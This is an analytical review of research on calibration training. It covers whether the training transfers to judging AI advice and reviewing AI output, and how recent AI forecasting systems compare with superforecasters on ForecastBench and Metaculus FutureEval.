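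Kelly and Mandel also argue that if the course had improved monitoring, the analysts who improved most on one task should have improved most on the other. The correlation between the two improvements was −0.06, and the correlation between the changes in overconfidence was −0.10. But if the course had lowered confidence in general, and more in some people than in others, those who lowered it most on intervals should also have lowered it most on true/false questions, making the second correlation positive. The result therefore doesn't favor either explanation. With 20 questions per test, the individual changes are also so noisy that a real link could easily have gone unnoticed.

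The analysts may instead have learned two separate habits. The advice to "start with a very wide range" applies only to intervals, so it could have helped there without affecting the true/false questions, where the premortem and the warnings about overconfidence made results worse.

The tournaments add evidence that training can do more than lower confidence. If everyone lowers their confidence by an amount *d*, and their average overconfidence was *b*, their Brier score falls by

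2*db* − *d*².

People who worked alone started out overconfident by 4.3 points, and training lowered their confidence by 1.4 points. A uniform reduction of that size would improve the score by 2 × 0.014 × 0.043 − 0.014², or about 0.001. Chang and colleagues measured gains of 0.01 to 0.025 (halved here to put them on the same scale). The two analyses cover somewhat different people and questions, so the comparison is rough, but lower confidence could explain perhaps a tenth of the benefit at most.

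False certainty doesn't account for the rest of the gain. Across all the groups, 7.8% of forecasts were made with 100% certainty, and these were right 84% of the time. Changing them all to 84% would improve the average score by 0.078 × 0.16², or 0.002. Most of the gain therefore probably came from better discrimination. The first year's scenario course supports this, since it improved Brier scores by 11% but, according to Moore and colleagues, did not affect calibration or overconfidence.

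Forecasters can improve at discrimination without improving at monitoring their own knowledge. A forecaster who looks up a base rate or reads the news more often knows more about the question, but may be no better at judging how much she knows. The training taught people both how to forecast and how to be calibrated, so the trials can't separate the effects of the two.

If training teaches each person to correct their own error, overconfident people should become less confident and underconfident people more confident, so overconfidence should vary less from person to person. Among people who worked alone, the standard deviation of overconfidence did not shrink. It was 9.4 points without training and 9.7 with it, which is what a general lowering of confidence would produce. In teams it was 12.5 points without training and 7.3 with it, so training and discussion together may have helped people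 correct errors in both directions. However, the data include people who made very few forecasts, and their apparent overconfidence is mostly chance.

The trials support the view that short courses mainly lower confidence, and that lessons in forecasting also make people more accurate. No trial has yet run the most direct test of whether training improves monitoring, though Kelly and Mandel suggest something close to it. Researchers could randomly assign people to train on hard or easy questions, then test everyone on both. If training on easy questions raised confidence where it was too low without making people overconfident on hard questions, that would be good evidence of better monitoring. If people just became more confident after easy questions and less confident after hard ones, they would only have learned how hard their training questions were on average.

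Kadane and Lichtenstein objected that it may be a mistake to train people to be calibrated at all. Their theorems imply that someone who gets no feedback and sees the events as related shouldn't expect her hit rate to match her probabilities, so a mismatch need not be a reason to change her next forecast. This objection is sound for a small batch of related questions but weaker for a quiz on hundreds of unrelated facts, where bad luck is unlikely to explain a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

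If an organization's staff are overconfident on the kind of question that matters, a course that lowers their confidence will help, even if they don't come to understand themselves any better. But the organization has to check for overconfidence first. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 real forecasts by intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were already underconfident. This course could make calibration worse for people like them.

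## Whether calibration training carries over to work on AI

A course that reduces overconfidence on quiz questions helps AI safety only if the effect carries over to judgments about AI. Researchers have tested this most directly for decisions about whether to accept an AI system's advice. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The evidence for forecasting and risk estimation is indirect and comes mainly from studies of whether training transfers between other subjects.

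### How self-confidence affects the use of advice

Suppose a person answers yes/no questions and is right 70% of the time, but claims 90% confidence in every answer. Her adviser is right 80% of the time and claims 80% confidence. If she goes with whichever answer has the higher stated confidence, she always keeps her own and is right 70% of the time. If she were calibrated and claimed 70%, she would always follow the adviser and be right 80% of the time.

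The whole loss comes from the questions on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 38 questions out of 100, and the adviser is right on 24 of those while she is right on 14.

But a person who says 70% every time only copies the adviser. To do better than the adviser, she has to know which of her own answers are good. Say she is right on 90% of the easy half of the questions and guesses on the other half:

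| Her stated confidence | What she does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | Keeps all her answers | 70% |
| 70% on everything | Always follows the adviser | 80% |
| 90% on easy questions, 50% on hard ones | Follows the adviser only on hard questions | 85% |

Short courses seem mainly to lower people's confidence, which would raise her accuracy to 80% but not to 85%. Lower confidence can also reduce her accuracy. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time and a course has taught her to report 55% confidence in her own answers, she will defer to the adviser and lose ten percentage points of accuracy.

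*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) builds a framework on this idea. It classifies each answer by whether the person's confidence was high or low and whether the answer was right. High confidence in a right answer and low confidence in a wrong one count as matches, and the other two combinations count as mismatches. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer is likely to reject good advice, and someone who is unsure of a right answer is likely to accept bad advice. The framework classifies the AI's answers in the same way.

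Mismatches can occur even when calibration is perfect. The AI system in their experiments gave 20 predictions. It was right on nine of the ten it was about 90% sure of and six of the ten it was about 60% sure of. Although this is perfect calibration, seven of the predictions count as mismatches, because six were right with low confidence and one was wrong with high confidence. Reducing mismatches much further would take better discrimination between right and wrong predictions.

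### Ma and colleagues' three studies

In the first study, 94 people read profiles that listed facts such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence from 50% to 100%, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. The AI was a simple statistical model that was right on 15 of the 20 profiles.

Ma and colleagues defined under-reliance as how often a person's final answer was wrong when the AI was right, and over-reliance as how often it was wrong when the AI was also wrong. Worse calibration was correlated with more under-reliance (0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). But both measures also count people who were wrong from the start and never changed their answers. People who are bad at a task tend to be overconfident and to give wrong final answers, so the correlations may partly reflect skill.

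The second study compared three ways of calibrating people, without any AI advice. Another 241 people made ten predictions and then 20 more, using one of the methods or none:

| Method | What participants did | Calibration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Wrote down which facts favored the other answer and why they might be wrong | Better | Better |
| Bet | Bet up to ten coins on each prediction | No significant change | Better |
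| Feedback | Made 20 extra predictions first, with the right answer after each and a calibration curve at the end | Better | Better |

Thinking of the opposite, a version of the premortem, made the task more demanding. Participants who used no method were the worst calibrated, but they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the first and third groups rated theirs.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the bets failed because losing coins was not motivating enough, and ten coins were worth only five cents. The payoff was also flawed because participants won or lost exactly what they bet, so anyone even 51% sure of an answer would gain the most on average by betting the maximum. Participants therefore had no reason to distinguish 60% from 95%, much as a scoring rule based on the plain distance between forecast and outcome rewards exaggeration.

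For the third study, Ma and colleagues chose the feedback method. They gave 57 people the feedback session and 60 people none, and then all 117 made predictions with the AI's advice and confidence on display. The trained group differed from the untrained group as follows:

| Measure | Trained group |
|---|---|
| Calibration error before seeing the advice | Lower |
| Siding with the more confident party in a disagreement | More often |
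| Under-reliance | Lower |
| Over-reliance | No significant difference |
| Final accuracy when the first answer differed from the AI's | No significant difference |
| Accuracy before seeing the advice | Higher |
| Final accuracy | Higher |

The trained group's final accuracy was above the AI's 75%, while the untrained group's was not. This is the best available evidence that calibration training can help people who work with AI. It is weaker evidence that training improved their use of advice, because the trained group was already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, and the advice did not raise its accuracy significantly.

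The lower under-reliance could have the same cause. Suppose people ignored the AI completely and were equally accurate whether it was right or wrong. If practice raised their accuracy from 70% to 78%, their under-reliance would fall from 30% to 22%, although they had never relied on the AI at all. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the profiles, the measures are tied together by

final accuracy = 1 − 0.75 × under-reliance − 0.25 × over-reliance.

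Lower under-reliance and higher accuracy are therefore largely the same result. Accuracy in cases where people initially disagreed with the AI is more informative, and it did not improve significantly.

The feedback session also gave the trained group 20 extra practice questions with answers, so they may simply have learned more about incomes. Ma and colleagues think that calibration made people reason more carefully. The second study gives some support to this, since people who thought of the opposite or placed bets became more accurate without seeing any answers. The third study can't separate the two explanations.

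The lack of improvement in over-reliance matters more for AI safety, where the main fear is that a reviewer will approve something harmful. With only five wrong predictions per person, the study had little power to detect a change. But the trained group made more errors than the untrained group when the AI's confidence didn't match its correctness, which is when siding with the more confident party works badly. Given the mix of profiles described above, most of these cases would be correct predictions made with low confidence, so the finding is weak evidence about an AI that is confidently wrong. Ma and colleagues advise designers to check the AI's calibration before they try to improve the users'.

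### What later experiments add

No later experiment seems to have repeated the training. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists reflection on one's own confidence among the aids that can help people use AI advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* links better self-confidence to better reliance, but both papers rely on work by Ma and colleagues. More recent experiments test parts of the mechanism.

Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, confirmed that confident people take less advice. Their 121 participants predicted whether share prices would rise or fall. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its prediction 23% of the time if they had been confident and 42% if they had not. The abstract's claim that shaping people's confidence can improve team performance by nearly 50% is based on a scenario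 that assumes perfect control over confidence, not on training anyone.

Their data also suggest that a course that makes people unsure could leave them less selective about whose advice they take. The researchers told participants at random that the AI was right either 51% or 80% of the time. Confident people accepted its predictions 30% of the time when they believed the higher figure and 16% when they believed the lower one. For unsure people the rates were 45% and 40%, so they deferred almost as readily to an AI they believed was barely better than chance. However, the questions people felt unsure about may also have differed from the ones they felt confident about.

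*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that working with an AI can itself change how confident people are. Its 270 participants made 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated an average confidence of about 80%. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own. Their average confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. For most of them this made calibration worse, because they were already overconfident and the AI was even more confident. No group worked without the AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the change.

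Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. The drift was weaker in that group and no longer statistically significant by the last stage. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that feedback helps. But it also suggests that the effect of a single course taken before people start using an AI may wear off as they pick up the AI's confidence. Ma and colleagues could not have detected this because they tested their participants straight after the training.

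Accuracy did not change significantly over the 120 predictions, even though half of the participants received feedback. This is some evidence that 20 practice questions did not teach Ma and colleagues' participants much about incomes.

The two teams disagree about over-reliance. When the AI acted as an adviser, Li and colleagues found that people with worse calibration under-relied on it more and had lower final accuracy, but over-relied on it less. They counted over-reliance only when someone abandoned a right answer after a wrong suggestion, whereas Ma and colleagues also counted people who were wrong from the start. The narrower definition better fits the mechanism, which is that overconfident people ignore advice and are therefore protected when it is bad. If so, a course that reduces overconfidence should increase over-reliance a little. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often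 the AI is wrong and how much damage an accepted error does.

In everyday use, accepting more of an AI's good answers may well be worth accepting more of its errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with a computer, reports that they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled on 1.7%. It also cites a review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. For an overseer, however, one accepted error may do more harm than many rejected good answers.

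Learning when to distrust the AI might reduce over-reliance more than learning about oneself. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right about which color of dot was more common in a short animation. The colors were equally common, so participants could learn only from the AI's stated confidence and the feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time, and its stated confidence was accurate, too high, too low or reversed. When it was reversed, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

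| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People working with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end. The median participant finished in about nine minutes, far less time than most calibration courses take. Ma and colleagues' training did not reduce this kind of error.

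But the task was unusually easy to learn. The AI's confidence was almost always higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, while for the chatbots that Steyvers and colleagues tested earlier, this was true only 75% to 78% of the time. Participants also had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's. When the AI was instead more confident in its wrong answers, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, so experience may not protect a reviewer from a system that is most persuasive when it is wrong. Ma and colleagues propose training people on their own confidence and the AI's together, which neither team has tried.

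### Transfer from one subject to another

Most calibration courses use general-knowledge questions, so their value for AI work depends on whether the skill transfers to other subjects. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering. They gave 80% confidence ranges for general-knowledge quantities, such as the number of countries the Nile crosses. The researchers then sent 27 of them a document that explained overconfidence, showed them their own results and advised wider ranges. Everyone then took a second general-knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering.

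In the trained group, the share of general-knowledge ranges that contained the true value rose from 42% to 59%, well above the control group's share but still far below 80%. The two groups did almost equally well on the engineering questions. These questions had the same format, so the trained participants only had to apply the same advice to a subject they knew better. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the participants didn't recognize that the advice applied.

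The trained group's own scores look more encouraging. About 50% of its engineering ranges contained the true value, eight points more than on the first general-knowledge test. The control group's results did not change significantly between tests. On that comparison, about half of the improvement on general knowledge carried over to engineering. The eight-point gain has a standard error of about three points, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly as large as the gain on general knowledge.

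In the control group, 72% had already studied calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group, and this imbalance could also hide transfer. The researchers moved two people who failed a quiz on the training material into the control group, which further weakens any random comparison between the groups. The study is best read as weak evidence of partial transfer.

Earlier work, as Babadimas and colleagues summarize it, also found limited transfer between tasks. In 1961, Adams and Adams trained people on a series of different tasks and found that the trainees improved less on a task they had not practiced. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees improved on similar tasks but not on dissimilar ones. Bornstein and Zickafoose reported in 1999 that practice on general knowledge made people less overconfident about what they remembered as eyewitnesses, but did not improve their calibration or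 discrimination. Varied training may help people see what the tasks have in common, which would explain why Adams and Adams had somewhat more success.

Claims for commercial training go further. Douglas Hubbard, whose firm sells the course that Kelly and Mandel tested, says in a book that chief technology officers made more accurate predictions about new technology after his training. The forum post *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?* reports that Hubbard was asked for published evidence that trivia practice improves real forecasts. He pointed to his book, a Wikipedia page and the book *Superforecasting*. According to the post, the first two cite only one study, from 1980.

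These results are relevant to a study by Murray and colleagues, who gave ransomware experts "simple calibration exercises" before asking them how AI would help criminals. If the exercises used ordinary facts, the experts may have learned to give wider ranges on similar questions but returned to their usual habits when estimating the number of attackers.

Transfer from short to long horizons is even less certain, and no published study seems to have tested whether practice at forecasting the next month improves forecasts for the next decade. It plausibly should, because most people give ranges that are too narrow, and a habit of giving wider ones ought to help at any horizon. But practice on short-run questions also teaches people that most things change slowly, which may not be true over ten years.

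### Why work on AI teaches calibration badly

Unlike a weather forecaster, someone who estimates the chance of an AI disaster by 2030 waits years for the answer, and if no disaster happens, 1% and 10% will both look reasonable. Even annual forecasts of benchmark scores give feedback only once a year, and many of the results often share a cause.

Rapid progress in AI also makes old feedback misleading. Suppose a reviewer checks hundreds of a model's answers and finds that 25% are wrong. She becomes well calibrated by giving a typical answer a 75% chance of being right. If her company then switches to a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the same estimate makes her underconfident by 20 percentage points. If the company also gives the new model harder work, she may become overconfident instead. Weather forecasters can use decades of records because the climate changes slowly, but the reviewer's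 records go out of date with each new model.

Forecasters of AI progress also do not learn from calibration training whether their predictions will be too high or too low. Suppose a forecaster's median predictions of benchmark scores are 20 points too low on average, and her errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she widens her ranges equally on both sides, they must extend about 33 points each way to contain 90% of the results. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a range 66 points wide is almost useless. If she knew about the bias and raised her medians by 20 points, she would need ranges only half as wide.

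A forecaster can't be sure that the bias will last, though. If she had learned from the 2022 benchmark results to add a large margin, she would probably have overshot in 2023, when Steinhardt's and Metaculus's unadjusted forecasts were about right. She needs information about AI, such as recent test results or planned increases in computing power, to predict the direction of the next surprise. Calibration training can teach her to allow for surprises in both directions, which protects her from the worst mistakes but won't make her forecasts much more useful.

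### Practice that could give people feedback

Organizations could practice on work on AI that produces quick answers, such as short-run questions about whether a company will release a model this month or whether a new system will beat the record on a benchmark. Detecting ten points of overconfidence at the 80% level takes roughly 140 independent forecasts, so someone who answered five such questions a week would need about 28 weeks. The AI Digest and the Forecasting Research Institute already collect and publish forecasts on AI, though mostly over longer periods and mainly as group medians. Steinhardt has published scores for his own forecasts. None of them appears to have compared trained forecasters with untrained ones on AI questions.

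Companies could also ask their staff to predict the results of an evaluation before anyone runs it. Such a prediction is close to the judgment that matters in a release decision, and staff may learn within days how accurate they were. METR similarly asked developers and outside experts to forecast how much AI would speed up work in its 2025 trial, and it published how far off they were. Murray and colleagues hope to do the same with uplift studies.

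Forecasting one model's evaluation results gives staff less practice than the number of evaluations suggests, because the results are correlated. If 30 results have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they provide only about as much information as three independent results. Staff would have to forecast results for many models before they could learn much about their calibration. They would also need to record their forecasts before seeing partial results, which would reveal part of the answer.

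The most practical exercise for people who review AI output is to plant known errors among real tasks. Reviewers state how likely each item is to contain an error, and the organizers can score the answers the same day. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) used a planted error in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. Participants planned events such as a camping trip and could use a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had removed a key step. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed important information. In a second experiment with 300 people, participants randomly assigned to receive advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

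Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, so nobody can calculate their calibration. But ordinary experience of taking flawed advice raised participants' confidence, which shows why reviewers might need this practice. The experiment also shows that a planted error can be an omission, which is harder to notice than a false statement. Murray and colleagues also planted errors in a risk model, but to test one reviewer rather than to train anyone.

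Planted errors can teach the wrong confidence if they are much more common than real ones. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (practice) | 73% | 7% |
| 2% (real work) | 14% | 0.5% |

After enough practice on batches with planted errors, a reviewer might rightly be about 73% sure that an answer she flagged was wrong. In real work, where errors are rarer, the same confidence would be about five times too high, even though she is just as good at spotting errors. Organizers can reduce the problem by varying the error rate between batches and telling reviewers what it is, so that they learn to combine it with what they see in each answer. Making planted errors resemble real ones is harder, because people who write mistakes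 may choose ones that others notice easily.

Reviewers could also practice with different displays of the AI's confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing people the AI's confidence improved their reliance on the AI, while a display built around human feedback changed little. Ma and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from showing it. A method that helps reviewers on one task will therefore need to be tested again on the next.

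No AI company or evaluation institute appears to have published results from regular calibration practice for its reviewers or risk assessors. Some may do it privately, but without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether it works.

### The missing trial

To find out whether calibration training improves work on AI, researchers would have to separate it from ordinary practice, which Ma and colleagues' third study did not do. They could randomly assign people to four courses of equal length:

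| Practice material | Right answers only | Right answers plus feedback on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Course A | Course B |
| AI output with planted errors | Course C | Course D |

Comparing A with B on a test of AI work would show whether general calibration training carries over. Comparing C with D would show whether calibration feedback adds anything to practice with AI output. If B and D did equally well, organizations could buy an ordinary calibration course instead of writing new material for every model.

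The participants should be people who do this work, such as evaluators, content reviewers and risk specialists. They should be tested on output from a model that none of them saw in training. Some tasks should be easy enough that untrained people are underconfident on them, since a course that only lowers confidence would worsen results there. The adviser should be better than the participants on some tasks and worse on others, so that nobody can do well by always deferring. Researchers should repeat the test about six months later with a newer model to see whether the training has gone out of date.

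The Brier score, split into calibration and discrimination, would show what had changed in people's probabilities. The main result should be a penalty score for their decisions. Suppose that a missed error adds 20 points and a false alarm adds one, and that five of 100 answers are wrong. A reviewer who flags everything gets 95 points. One who misses two errors and raises ten false alarms gets 50, and one who catches all five errors but raises 30 false alarms gets 30. With this score, a course can't succeed just by making people suspicious of everything.

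The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors on average, each sees 20 of them, and their underlying ability varies by about 15 points. Detecting a five-point improvement four times out of five would then take about 220 people per course, and detecting a ten-point improvement would take about 55. Researchers could recruit 220 freelancers per course, but probably not 220 specialists, since Murray and colleagues could recruit only nine for their ransomware study.

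Forecasting needs a separate trial, and adding participants would not shorten it much. If a course teaches people to give wider ranges, its graduates will score well in a year when AI progress surprises everyone and badly in a year when it doesn't. Even with thousands of forecasters, researchers who had only one year of results could mistake that year's luck for an effect of the training, so they would have to run the trial for several years.

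## What human calibration adds now that AI systems forecast well

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. A calibration course used to be worth its cost if trained people gave better probabilities than untrained ones, but an organization can now also get a probability from an AI system for a few dollars.

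### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. Each round has 250 market questions from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. As Epoch AI explains, perfect forecasts score 100 and uninformed guesses score 50.

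The standard for human performance comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, describes how this works for market questions:

score = 100 × (1 − √(*B* − *M* + *C*))

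*B* is the forecaster's Brier score, *M* is the Brier score of the market price on the same questions, and *C* is the market's average Brier score over all the benchmark's market questions. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, and the market had 0.1003 on the same questions. In August 2026 *C* was 0.0769, so the superforecasters scored 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6. A forecaster exactly as accurate as the market would have scored 72.3.

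*C* changes as new questions resolve, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same day. In April the same superforecasters had scored 80.3 on market questions, and their forecasts hadn't changed since 2024.

### The finding of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was less accurate than the superforecasters, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values from 0.14 to 0.16. P-values this high mean that the tests didn't detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

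By the autumn, superforecasters and the best specialized AI systems had very close scores. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August, ahead of the superforecasters' 75.6. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgment, because language models may have an advantage on questions that mostly require looking up data. But only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, so a few surprising outcomes could have reversed the order.

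Parity also came sooner than most forecasters had expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. Eight months later, the best system was 0.1 points short of the superforecasters' score.

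### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus runs a fairer comparison called FutureEval, in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. Developers enter forecasting programs, or bots, and ten professional forecasters (Pros) answer some of the questions without the bots seeing their forecasts. In spring 2026 there were 173 bots and 297 questions, 99 of which the Pros also answered. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions didn't help a bot join the team. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

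The points in FutureEval come from the logarithmic score. On a yes/no question, a lead of one point means giving about 1% more probability to what happened, such as 50.5% instead of 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how the bot team has done against the Pros:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
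| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer lead of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935, and the interval in the last row is calculated from those two numbers. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring result, but its wider interval makes it less precise. Either team could have been several points better than the other. The large change came between mid-2025 and spring 2026, when the Pros' lead fell by almost 19 points.

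In spring, nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining bots helps only if the bots are good. In summer, the ten best bots together nearly matched the Pros, but the median forecast of all 274 bots scored 12 points below them.

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest with about fifty questions each season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places and an AI came third in the cup before last summer's. On September 5, 2026, an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

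With hundreds of entrants and so few questions, the winner of any cup is partly lucky. Three AI systems finishing in the top five is stronger evidence of AI forecasting skill than the first-place finish alone. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, so FutureEval is the more demanding test.

### Disputes over the human baseline and market prices

The most detailed objections to the parity finding come from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and would lose business if machines replaced them. The company's *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The institute itself warns that its comparison grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster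 round for fall 2026.

FutureEval largely answers the complaint about old human forecasts. In July, Good Judgment could still cite the Pros' large lead on FutureEval, but the spring results, released in September, showed that most of that lead was gone. The complaint about teamwork is still partly valid, because taking the median of ten people's forecasts is not the same as letting them discuss the question.

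Another objection is that AI systems may just copy the market. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Among ForecastBench's own baseline models, which can't search for news, the median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Dominus calculated that copying the price exactly would score 70.9 on market questions, so these models would have done better by doing that.

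The superforecasters also had the market price, and both they and Cassi's system scored higher than an entry that copied it would have. But of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better only without the correction. Dominus thinks it is fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but not for Cassi's system. The institute singled that system out for ranking so high on much the same questions, and the best of several hundred entries will tend to look better than it is.

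Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the cut came. This one outcome can't show which forecast was better calibrated, because it is consistent with both. The record is also short, because there are only eight scheduled decisions a year.

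Some AI developers say they can beat markets. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch made 6% in about three months by betting $100,000 where its AI disagreed with the market. These bets show that an AI system doesn't have to follow the market price, but a 6% gain in one summer could easily be luck.

### Questions that the tests leave out

All these contests favor questions that resolve soon, since organizers need the answers. On ForecastBench, half the market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which implies that they are nearly settled. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

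Safety decisions often need conditional forecasts. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know the chance of serious harm if it releases now and the chance if it waits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that draws on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year before the post. The staff expect gradual improvement but think that AI systems are still worse at this than top superforecasters, and they were working on a new test.

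Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who treats it as a causal one. Suppose companies delay only the models that worry them most. Harm might then be more common after delayed releases than after releases on schedule, even if every delay makes its model safer. Nobody can measure a delay's effect directly by releasing the same model both with and without it under identical conditions. The institute is therefore studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

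Long-range forecasts have hardly any track record, whether people or AI systems make them. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but also that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this. The lack of results is a good reason to distrust AI systems on such questions, but it doesn't justify trusting people instead.

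### People who forecast with an AI assistant

Organizations can combine human and machine forecasting by giving people an AI assistant. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) reports an early experiment in which 991 people were asked to answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult a language model designed to give good forecasting advice. Others had one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

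People with either of the stronger assistants were between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group. The bad adviser was surprisingly helpful, perhaps because both assistants helped people find facts and think about the question, which would have been useful whatever probabilities they recommended. Without one question that had an outsized effect on the results, the good adviser improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The study had many participants but only six questions, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

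This comparison shows that a better assistant helps people, but not that people improve on the assistant. To test whether they do, researchers need to score the assistant's forecasts alone on the same questions. The answer may have changed since 2024, when models made more mistakes that a person could correct.

A person can improve an AI's forecast even if she is less accurate, provided that she makes different mistakes. Suppose the AI's forecasts typically miss the ideal probability by 10 percentage points and the person's miss by 15. If their errors are independent, the average of the two forecasts typically misses by

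√(10² + 15²) / 2 ≈ 9 points,

which is better than the AI alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average misses by about 10.9 points, and the person makes the forecast worse. She could still help if her forecast got less weight, but the benefit would be small. Reading the AI's forecast first will probably raise the correlation, so it is better for her to write down her own forecast before she sees the machine's.

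*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one AI system, gives some evidence that machines and human crowds make different mistakes. The system was less accurate than the consensus in active prediction markets, but its forecasts differed from the consensus in ways that could make a combination of the two more accurate. AI systems have become more accurate since then, so the market may now add less.

A more recent study, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), combines human and AI judgments. Its data include 21,302 forecasts by 500 people on ForecastBench questions. The study converts every probability above 50% to "yes" and every one below 50% to "no". Because forecasts of 51% and 99% then count the same, it can't show whether better calibrated people would contribute more.

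Top forecasters already use AI for research, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen. If the Pros did too, FutureEval's summer contest partly compared people using AI with AI alone. The Pros' advantage was too small to detect, but the interval allows for one of up to about six points, and nobody assigned the Pros to work with or without AI. It is still unclear whether a skilled person improves on the best systems of 2026.

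### Why machine forecasts make training less valuable

There is good evidence that AI systems can replace most of what a training course provides on short-run questions with clear answers. On ForecastBench, ordinary people score 62.8 and the best AI systems score 68.8, which imply Brier scores of about 0.138 and 0.097. Training improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. The same improvement would raise ordinary people's ForecastBench score to about 64 or 65. This comparison is rough because it combines results from different people and questions, but the remaining gap between people and AI systems is large.

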